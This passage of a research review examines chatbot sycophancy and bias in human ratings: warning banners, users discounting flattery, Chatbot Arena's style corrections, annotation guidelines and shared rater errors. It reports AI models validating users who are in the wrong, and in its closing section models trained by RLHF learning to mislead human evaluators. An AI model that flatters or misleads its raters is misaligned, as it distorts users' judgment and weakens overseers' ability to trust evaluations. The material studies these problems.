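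After the experiment, the researchers told all participants that the chatbot's supportive stance had been assigned and was not a real judgment of their behaviour. But participants had already answered the questions about being in the right and making amends. Asking those questions again after this explanation would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the chatbot's approval still influences people who know it meant nothing.

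Warnings can reduce some kinds of influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. Participants' average support for a policy rose from 50 out of 100 before the conversation to 61 afterward. Someone can prepare to argue against a chatbot that promotes a policy, but resisting one that sides with her in a quarrel would require her to argue against her own position.

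But people don't resist every kind of sycophancy about politics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

### Users who seem to allow for flattery

The best evidence that people can cope with sycophancy comes from an experiment in which nobody warned them about it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30. Some tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, had a correct answer. Others, such as choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, depended on people's preferences or values. Many of the decisions affected what participants earned.

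Before each decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then decided alone. In the rest, they first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. They opened with a suggested message, which they could edit, telling the chatbot which way they were leaning. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

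The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, than those of people who decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. If participants had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, their choices should have ended up further apart.

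Ten of the 30 tasks showed signs of this convergence, and only one showed signs of divergence. Convergence isn't always an improvement, since people can reasonably differ about, for example, how much to give a stranger. But in tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot's information supports giving the stranger $1, but the chatbot shifts its suggestion by 30 cents towards whatever the user already favours. It suggests $1.30 to a generous user and 70 cents to a stingy one. If both users know about the 30 cents, they can work out that the unshifted figure is $1, and both will move towards it. If the shift increases to 60 cents and they still allow for only 30, the generous user will arrive at $1.30 and the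 stingy one at 70 cents.

The results fit this account. The more sycophantic chatbot made people's choices converge significantly less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't drive them further apart than if they had decided alone. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of how it behaves, also converged more. Conlon and Schwardmann describe users as "adjusting for its sycophancy on average while reacting to it on the margin".

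Conlon and Schwardmann inferred this adjustment from people's choices rather than observing it directly. The chatbot also gave people facts and arguments they might have missed, which would have helped even someone who had never heard of sycophancy. Convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more facts or gave more arguments against the participant's leaning. There was no evidence that opposing arguments were more strongly linked to convergence than supporting ones, though one might expect users who were allowing for flattery to give opposing arguments special weight, since a flatterer has no reason to offer them.

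Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings for sycophantic answers, but they compared them with answers from a chatbot that did not take the user's side. The results of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* suggest how both findings could be true. Its participants marked down a chatbot for being objective but did not rate it significantly higher for being more sycophantic. People may want about as much validation as ordinary chatbots already provide.

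### How both results could be true

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that was not sycophantic. A flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than a candid one. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots, the more sycophantic one also had the worse effect, doing less to draw people away from their initial leanings.

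The chatbots also differed in how much useful information they gave people. About 38% of the considerations that Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning. The chatbot in the warning-label experiment had instructions to treat the user as justified whatever had happened, so a careful user could learn much less from it.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the right. Approval from a candid adviser, who supports people 80% of the time when they are right and 20% when they are wrong, should raise that to 80%. If the adviser's rates are 95% and 90%, approval should raise it only to about 51%. If the adviser supports everyone, approval should leave her estimate at 50%. To allow for this kind of sycophancy, she has to ignore the chatbot's verdict altogether, and people find it hard to ignore a source completely even when they know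 it is worthless, as Ota and colleagues found with coloured squares.

A third difference is how much the answer affected people's view of themselves. An estimate of a tax bill matters little to most people's pride, but they may badly want to hear that they treated a friend fairly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and those without one, so the subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. But none of their tasks asked people to judge their own behavior in a quarrel.

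Longer use may also matter. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and simulations to study how people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after extended conversations with chatbots. They argue that this could happen even to someone who updated her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to the chatbot for about three minutes at a time, on a new subject each time, so a belief had little chance to build up.

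If users do discount the flattery they expect, a warning should help only those who expect too little of it. Some participants may already have known the information in the banner, which could be another reason the banners had so little effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because sycophancy clearly influenced people in the similar experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The general warning also didn't include how often this chatbot supports people who are in the wrong, which users would need to know to correct for its flattery more accurately.

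### From users to raters

The participants in the warning-label experiment were users discussing their own affairs, so the results may not apply to paid raters assessing other people's conversations. If a chatbot tells a user he was right to shout at his brother, a rater reading the conversation isn't the one being flattered and may notice the flattery more easily.

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to an annotator's position. Its 804 participants each read a description of someone else's conflict and one reply from a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, the same difference as in the live conversations. Flattery can therefore raise ratings even when it concerns someone else's behaviour. But the researchers asked participants to take the user's perspective when judging the conflict and did not warn them about sycophancy, so annotators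 with different instructions might do better.

Ordinary users also rate chatbots, and developers can train on those ratings. This became a prominent concern after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. A warning that changes only people's opinion of an answer could still be useful here, because ratings record that opinion. The impact banner lowered quality ratings by 0.14 of a standard deviation. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, sycophancy had raised them by roughly 0.33, so if a banner lowered ratings by 0.14 only for flattering answers, it would cancel about two-fifths of their advantage.

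Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the banner lowers a sycophantic chatbot's ratings more than a candid one's, because everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot. People who read that a chatbot may validate them when they are wrong might also mark down a candid one, especially when it agrees with them for good reason. If the banner lowered both chatbots' ratings equally, training on those ratings would reward flattery as much as before.

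## Length and layout in public model comparisons

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, has corrected its scores for length and layout since August 2024. It adjusts the scores after people vote and doesn't try to change what they think of a chatbot, as a banner above a chat is meant to do.

Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's rankings. In 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

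### Adding style to the vote formula

The leaderboard calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, explains how to add style to it:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B + γ(s_A − s_B))))

Here q_A and q_B are the models' scores with style held equal, s_A and s_B measure the style of the two answers, and γ is the weight voters seem to give to style. A computer can estimate the scores and γ together from all the votes because voters compare the same two models many times, and the model with the longer answer varies from question to question. γ is positive if models tend to do better than usual when their answer is the longer one.

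Suppose model A is worse than model B by 0.5, but its answer has one more unit of style, and γ is 0.8. The sum in the formula is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so A wins about 57% of the votes. With style removed, the sum is −0.5 and A wins only 38%. A leaderboard that did not adjust for style would therefore rank the worse model higher.

LMSYS used four features: the length of the answer, and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. For each one, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A 520-word answer therefore counts as only slightly longer than a 500-word one (0.02), while a 40-word answer counts as much longer than a 20-word one (0.33). LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and estimated these weights:

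| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length matters far more than layout. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer wins 56% of the votes against an otherwise equal one, while an answer with one more unit of lists wins less than 51%. The real weights are much smaller than the 0.8 in the example. With a weight of 0.249, the worse model would win 44% of the votes, and its answers would have to be about two units longer to win half.

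Even so, correcting for style changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for layout | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

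The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with much larger models but fell well behind them. On a set of harder questions, GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first. Some of these changes in rank look bigger than they are, because many models had such similar scores that a small change could move one past several others.

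### Tone and the Llama 4 entry

The correction can only cover features that someone has measured. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their contests with neutral ones and 78% of those with negative ones. Once the formula included all the features, tone had a small weight and emoji had almost none.

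Answers with a negative tone may also lose votes because they are worse answers. One of LMArena's examples is a reply to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The reply tells the user off for a redundant phrase and then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A vote against this reply doesn't show whether the voter objected to its tone or its arithmetic.

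Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which came out the same month, to win votes. It entered this version on the leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and released a different one to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

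When LMArena corrected for style, tone and emoji, the experimental version and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Part of the experimental version's success therefore seems to have come from those features. But even its corrected score is for a model that the public can't use.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a ranking before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still test several unreleased versions privately. If a developer releases the version that wins the most votes, it selects for everything voters like, including features that the formula leaves out.

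### Style on the leaderboard in 2026

Arena publishes its rankings for text, image input, web search and documents both with and without the style correction. The correction seems to be the default for ordinary chat, but not for search. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the site went back to uncorrected rankings as the default for search in August 2025, because style had different effects there and needed further study. A style weight estimated from one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

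In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct two other biases it had found in votes cast during ordinary conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The correction for position is easier to justify than the one for length, because Arena picks the two models at random. An answer's position is therefore unrelated to its quality, and correcting for it removes only bias. An answer from the same company, however, may fit better with what came before.

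Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, also tracks signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the files a model makes. The Alignment Index, which followed in October, measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished.

### Longer answers in training data

Paid annotators also tend to choose longer answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons for training models, made by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. At least three annotators judged each pair and briefly explained their choices. They could look things up online but could not use chatbots. Annotators for science and code needed relevant qualifications or work experience.

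| | General | Science and maths | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length of preferred answers | 8.7% | 10.6% | 19.4% | 3.6% |
| Headings (preferred / rejected) | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.09 |
| Bold passages (preferred / rejected) | 3.5 / 2.3 | 4.3 / 3.0 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.0 / 1.7 |
| List items (preferred / rejected) | 5.6 / 4.9 | 7.2 / 6.1 | 5.8 / 4.4 | 6.2 / 5.8 |

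The gap in length is modest, at 144 characters for general questions, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. It still had a large effect on training, since a chatbot trained on the English comparisons wrote answers more than three times as long as before.

Some of the extra length was useful. The gap was largest for code, where the instructions told annotators to consider whether an answer contained enough explanatory comments, which make it longer. Wang and colleagues also suggest that annotators for general questions, who needed no particular expertise, may have preferred answers that explained the basics. A beginner can reasonably prefer such an answer, though an expert may find it tedious.

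### What clinicians prefer

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether experts' preferences are a good guide to safety. More than 700 clinicians compared pairs of anonymous answers from 13 models to medical questions. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant the answer was unsafe or could mislead someone.

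For about 5,200 pairs, the clinician who chose between the answers had also scored both of them:

| Score of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The clinicians' votes closely followed their own view of safety. When a clinician scored one answer as more harmless, she preferred it 93% of the time, and when she scored one as more accurate, she preferred it 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of pairs the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other, but almost all of these were ties, where the clinician had to choose on other grounds.

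The agreement may be inflated because the same person gave both judgments. A clinician who liked an answer for its clear layout may also have scored it as safer, which would be a halo effect. Scores from a second clinician who had not seen the vote would be a better test.

The picture is different for whole models. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative score for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in preference, with only 6.8%. Across the 12 models for which Elhassan and colleagues list both figures, the correlation between preference and failure rate works out at about −0.06, which is practically nothing. (The caption of their chart gives −0.61, which doesn't match the listed figures.)

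Clinicians may still have considered safety when they voted. In each vote, they compared two answers to the same question, but the failure rates pool different questions for different models. For example, models that can read images had to interpret heart traces, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A model given harder questions can win more votes than its rivals and still have a high failure rate. A hospital therefore can't learn from a preference leaderboard how often a model gives dangerous advice, even if every vote went to the safer answer.

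Winning answers were longer than losing ones, though Elhassan and colleagues show this only in a chart. But about 50% of long answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24% of short ones, and the figures for harmlessness were similar. Answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often, so the gap may be partly because the cases were harder. The failure rates may also be unreliable, because they are higher than the harmlessness failure rate listed for any single model.

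The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. On a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, compared with 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. But the clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine. An answer about headaches that leaves out the warning signs of a stroke is both incomplete and dangerous. The two groups also overlap considerably, since all the features together scored only 0.731.

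Elhassan and colleagues propose a different way to correct a ranking. If a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they reverse the clinician's vote before calculating the ranking. This doesn't penalise an answer for being long, but it requires someone to score every answer on each criterion, and any halo effect in those scores will carry over into the ranking.

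### Why votes can't separate length from quality

Long answers often contain more than short ones, as in the passport example. LMSYS acknowledges this problem with the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right.

Suppose voters don't care about length, but an answer one unit longer usually contains extra information worth 0.25 to them. The formula has no term for information, so it will give length a weight of about 0.25. The weight would be the same if the extra words were padding and voters liked long answers. In general, the estimated γ is roughly λ + δ, where λ is the effect of length itself and δ is the value of what usually comes with it. More votes make the estimate of this sum more precise, but they don't separate λ from δ.

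LMSYS's weight of 0.249 could therefore reflect bias, quality or both. If it reflects only bias, the correction is right. If it reflects only quality, the correction takes deserved credit from a model whose answers are typically one unit longer, and makes the ranking less fair.

The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula included length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was due to their appearing in longer answers. The weight for length might similarly shrink if the formula could account for how much useful information each answer contained.

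The formula also assumes that each feature has the same effect on every question and that its effect adds to the others. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that features such as length had weak effects on reward models individually but mattered in combination.

### What an experiment would add

An experiment can separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its content, but layout is easier to test. A website could remove the headings, bold type and lists from a random half of its answers without changing the words. If the plain versions lost more often, layout would have to be the reason. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and layout.

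Length is harder to isolate, because cutting an answer usually removes something useful. Researchers could instead pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says. If voters preferred the padded version, they would be responding to length itself (λ above).

Researchers could also keep length equal and vary quality, as some comparisons of legal answers have done. Wu and Aji's experiment included such a test, comparing correct and faulty answers that were both about 100 words long. Length can't explain why the crowd workers took off so few points for major errors, so they must have missed most of the errors or not minded them. They took off more for halving the length of a correct answer, but part of that may be a fair penalty for missing information.

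A matched-length test can't replace a leaderboard. Part of a model's skill is writing answers of the right length, and a test that fixes every answer at 100 words can't measure that.

None of these corrections make voters less susceptible to length, so a developer that trains a chatbot on the raw votes will still reward whatever voters liked unless it adds a similar correction to its reward model. It is unclear whether voters would choose differently if they knew about the effect. LMSYS publicised it in August 2024, and by April 2025 the weight for length had fallen only from 0.249 to 0.238. But most visitors had probably never read the post, and the models and the formula had changed in the meantime. A better test would show a random half of voters a note about length before they vote, and include some pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better and others in which the longer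 one is. If the note only made people suspicious of long answers, they would get more of the first kind right and more of the second kind wrong.

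## How annotation projects instruct their raters

Paid annotators, unlike visitors who vote on a leaderboard, read instructions before they judge anything. These instructions are the obvious place for developers to warn raters about tone or length. Published instructions contain detailed rules about truth and some about length, but little about confident wording.

### What raters should reward

In 2022, OpenAI instructed the people who rated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpful answers were clear and did not ramble. If a question rested on a false premise, a truthful answer would reject it, and raters were to mark down a vague reply that the matter was unclear.

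OpenAI changed the order of these priorities during the project. Raters put helpfulness above truthfulness while producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in the final evaluations. A rater who chose a useful answer with a factual error may therefore have been following her instructions.

Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, drew partly on OpenAI's guidance but left much more to the rater. He defined the more helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and gave no advice about tone, length or confidence. A rater who likes assertive prose is therefore following the instructions when she chooses it, but a developer would be wrong to treat her choice as evidence that the answer is accurate.

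The guidelines for HelpSteer3, the 2025 data set in which annotators tended to prefer longer answers, are far more detailed. Wang and colleagues had annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and then choose between them. Overall helpfulness mattered most, followed by correctness and then clarity. Annotators had to weigh errors by importance rather than count them. For example, an answer that correctly names Spain as the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that names England and gets both details right.

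Annotators were told that length should have "no direct impact" on their choice in most cases. They were to penalise padding as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness, and to slightly favour the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. Yet 31% of their written reasons contained words about length, such as "concise" or "detailed", compared with 49% that contained words about correctness. This doesn't prove that they broke the rule, because "detailed" can also describe an answer that covers everything the user asked for.

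Under the guidelines, annotators were generally to prefer answers that used paragraphs, lists or tables to make them easier to read. The extra headings and lists in the preferred answers may therefore be partly due to the instructions rather than to a misleading impression.

The instructions contained no warning about confident wording. Annotators were to favour an answer that addressed uncertainty if the question had no definite answer, but this rule doesn't cover the boiling point of water on Everest, which has one. The Everest replies give the same wrong figure, so an annotator might reasonably call them tied. The rule for ties would then favour the flatly worded reply because it is shorter.

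Annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained on their choices would still score answers to such requests if users made them.

### Screening, agreement and pay

OpenAI screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. Annotators for an earlier HelpSteer data set had to pass a course and some trial assignments. Like frame-of-reference training, this kind of screening teaches or selects for a shared standard. If the researchers overrate confident prose, candidates who also overrate it are more likely to pass.

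High agreement between raters can also come partly from how a project cleans its data. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had first collected three to five ratings of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

The company that manages the annotators may influence their ratings too. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the English and code questions, usually called one answer "better" than the other. Translated's annotators, who judged the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. The questions also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

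The HelpSteer3 paper gives no pay rates. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, while Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

### How raters read two answers

Detailed instructions can help only if raters read the answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people online and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

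Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer, apart from the label that introduced it, but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answers they rejected than of those they chose. The researchers suggest that people often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. This saves time when the answer is obviously bad. But if the caveat in a hesitant reply or the only error in a confident one comes at the end, the rater may never read it, and a warning about tone can't correct for that.

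In 54% of trials, participants went back to something they had already read. In 38% they returned to the answer they eventually chose, and in 25% to the one they rejected. They may have been confirming a choice they had already made rather than looking for faults in it, or just looking again at the answer they were about to select.

Participants who re-read were more likely to agree, while those who moved back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree, perhaps because those pairs were harder to judge. Overall agreement was only fair, with a score of 0.25. HelpSteer3 used a different measure of agreement, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The study had no independent standard of which answer was better, so it can't show whether careful reading led to better choices.

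Reading with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, and some people in a pilot study complained about it. At the participants' average pace of about a third of a second per word, reading two typical answers in full would take around a minute and a half.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Even a rater who reads every word may not have a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot.

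They support this argument with data from two sets of ratings. In the first, people scored chatbot answers out of 100. The researchers found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Of 44 inconsistent cases in which the question and answer were exactly the same, the researchers classified 25 as showing no real preference and 14 as showing a preference that the rater had constructed on the spot. These labels depend on the researchers' own judgment of whether each exchange gave people anything to have an opinion about.

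In the second data set, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, but not the chatbot's answers. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

That figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Removing any large group of raters would change some close verdicts. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. The abstract's claim that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points seems overstated. If filtering means removing the less consistent half, and both halves rated the same requests, the overall average would rise by only about 6.6 points.

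Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project probably could not identify these raters with a questionnaire.

Repeating some items is a sensible way to find careless or undecided raters, but it won't detect a persistent impression. A rater who prefers the flat Everest reply every time she sees the pair will pass the test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks similarly can't detect a rater who consistently understands "helpful" differently from everyone else.

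### Stress as a possible source of bias

The work itself might also change raters' preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, stressful working conditions could make chatbots more sycophantic.

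The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. Its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reports describe repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge having much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

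They propose that auditors look for changes in raters' choices over time. Time stamps would show how long a rater had been working, and the questions would show how much distressing material she had recently seen. If her choices changed with either, after accounting for differences in the questions, models and instructions, that would support the hypothesis. The most direct version of this test needs records of individual raters, which developers don't usually release.

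The paper also gives an example of how a small change in raters' choices could affect a chatbot. Suppose 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. If raters would otherwise choose the two replies equally often, the comforting one is chosen 53% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12.

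Training can then enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the other one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. Nobody has measured the 20% or the 15 points, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

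Hiring more raters would not change the three-point shift in this example, as long as the same proportion were under strain. The reason is easiest to see with scores. Suppose each rater's score for a confident answer is wrong in two ways. She makes an individual error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of 1. She also shares a bias with all the other raters, which adds 0.3 to the score. Averaging the scores of n raters reduces the individual part to 1/√n but leaves the shared part as it was:

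| Number of raters | Standard error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

(The last column is the square root of 0.3² + 1/n.)

The average of a hundred raters is much more accurate than one rater's score, but it has a standard error of 0.1 around the wrong value. The usual 95% confidence interval would exclude the correct score, running from about 0.1 to 0.5 above it. Hiring another 9,900 raters would make the interval around the wrong value much narrower but barely reduce the total error.

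Groups of raters can also share errors that other groups don't, for instance because they work for the same vendor. This makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings within each group. The effective number of raters is then 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48.

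There is evidence from medical images that raters share errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them on average. Majority verdicts missed even more, and the miss rate rose as the researchers added votes.

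Majority voting amplified a tendency that most raters shared, as in the example of five raters and the flat Everest reply. When cancerous cells were less rare, individual students missed fewer than half of them, and adding votes reduced misses.

The students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, so their reluctance to call a cell cancerous was partly sensible. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had never done it. But that reluctance is a serious problem for a project meant to find cancer.

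Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. The top twelve in each contest won between $1 and $30. A third of the images had known answers, and after labeling each of these, users learned whether they were right. In the remaining images, 20% of the cells were cancerous.

When cancerous cells were just as rare among the images with feedback, users made far more misses than false alarms. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, the feedback shifted users' threshold for calling an image cancerous, so they made fewer misses and more false alarms, and the two kinds of error were more balanced.

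The researchers also tried to correct the bias afterwards. They asked some users how likely each cell was to be cancerous, used the images with known answers to measure how far off these estimates were, and adjusted the rest. With rare-cancer feedback, ordinary yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancerous cells, while the adjusted estimates missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The correction had to include the group's average, because adjusting each user's estimates separately increased the misses.

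The bias also carried over into AI models. Image classifiers trained on the ordinary votes missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the votes did.

A chatbot project could use the same approach by mixing in confident answers known to be wrong and hesitant ones known to be right. This would measure the raters' shared bias towards confidence, which agreement scores can't measure. But the method requires questions with known answers, and a correction based on trivia may not be right for medical or legal questions.

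### Testing a warning on annotators

The most direct way to test whether knowing about a misleading impression helps raters resist it would be to warn a random half of a project's annotators about confident tone, then compare how the two groups rate answers known to be right or wrong. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, and the closest ones involve quite different tasks.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on annotators who were counting things in pictures. They showed people and AI models 554 altered images, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked them to count the altered feature. A person or model might give the usual number without really looking. One version of the instructions warned people that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw.

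The warning barely changed people's accuracy, which was 97.5% without it and 97.8% with it, a gap of about two images. Their accuracy had little room to rise. Each figure is also based on the majority verdict of 25 annotators, so the warning could have reduced individual mistakes without changing the result. The AI models had much more room to improve, but the same warning raised their average accuracy only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

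Instructions can change preference data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to compare short sequences of moves in a simple grid game by a particular measure of success. The trained group's choices fitted that measure significantly better than a control group's. Unlike a warning about tone, which only tells raters what to disregard, this training taught people what to look for. Instructions can also make raters follow a developer's idea of quality whether or not that idea is right.

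Annotation projects may already have some of the data they need for a better test. In *Writing great instructions*, the data vendor Mercor advises clients to revise their instructions as annotators find problems, and to keep track of the versions. If a project added a warning about tone partway through, it could compare ratings from before and after. A randomised trial would be more convincing, because the questions, models and annotators may have changed at the same time as the instructions.

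## Raters facing a model trained on their approval

Most experiments on raters use answers that nobody has tuned to win the raters' approval. RLHF trains the model to win that approval, so if raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common. Raters can then do worse without having changed, because the answers have become harder to judge.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

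### Two tasks and three reward signals

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. Both tasks had a reliable standard of correctness. Several people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle, 34 on average.

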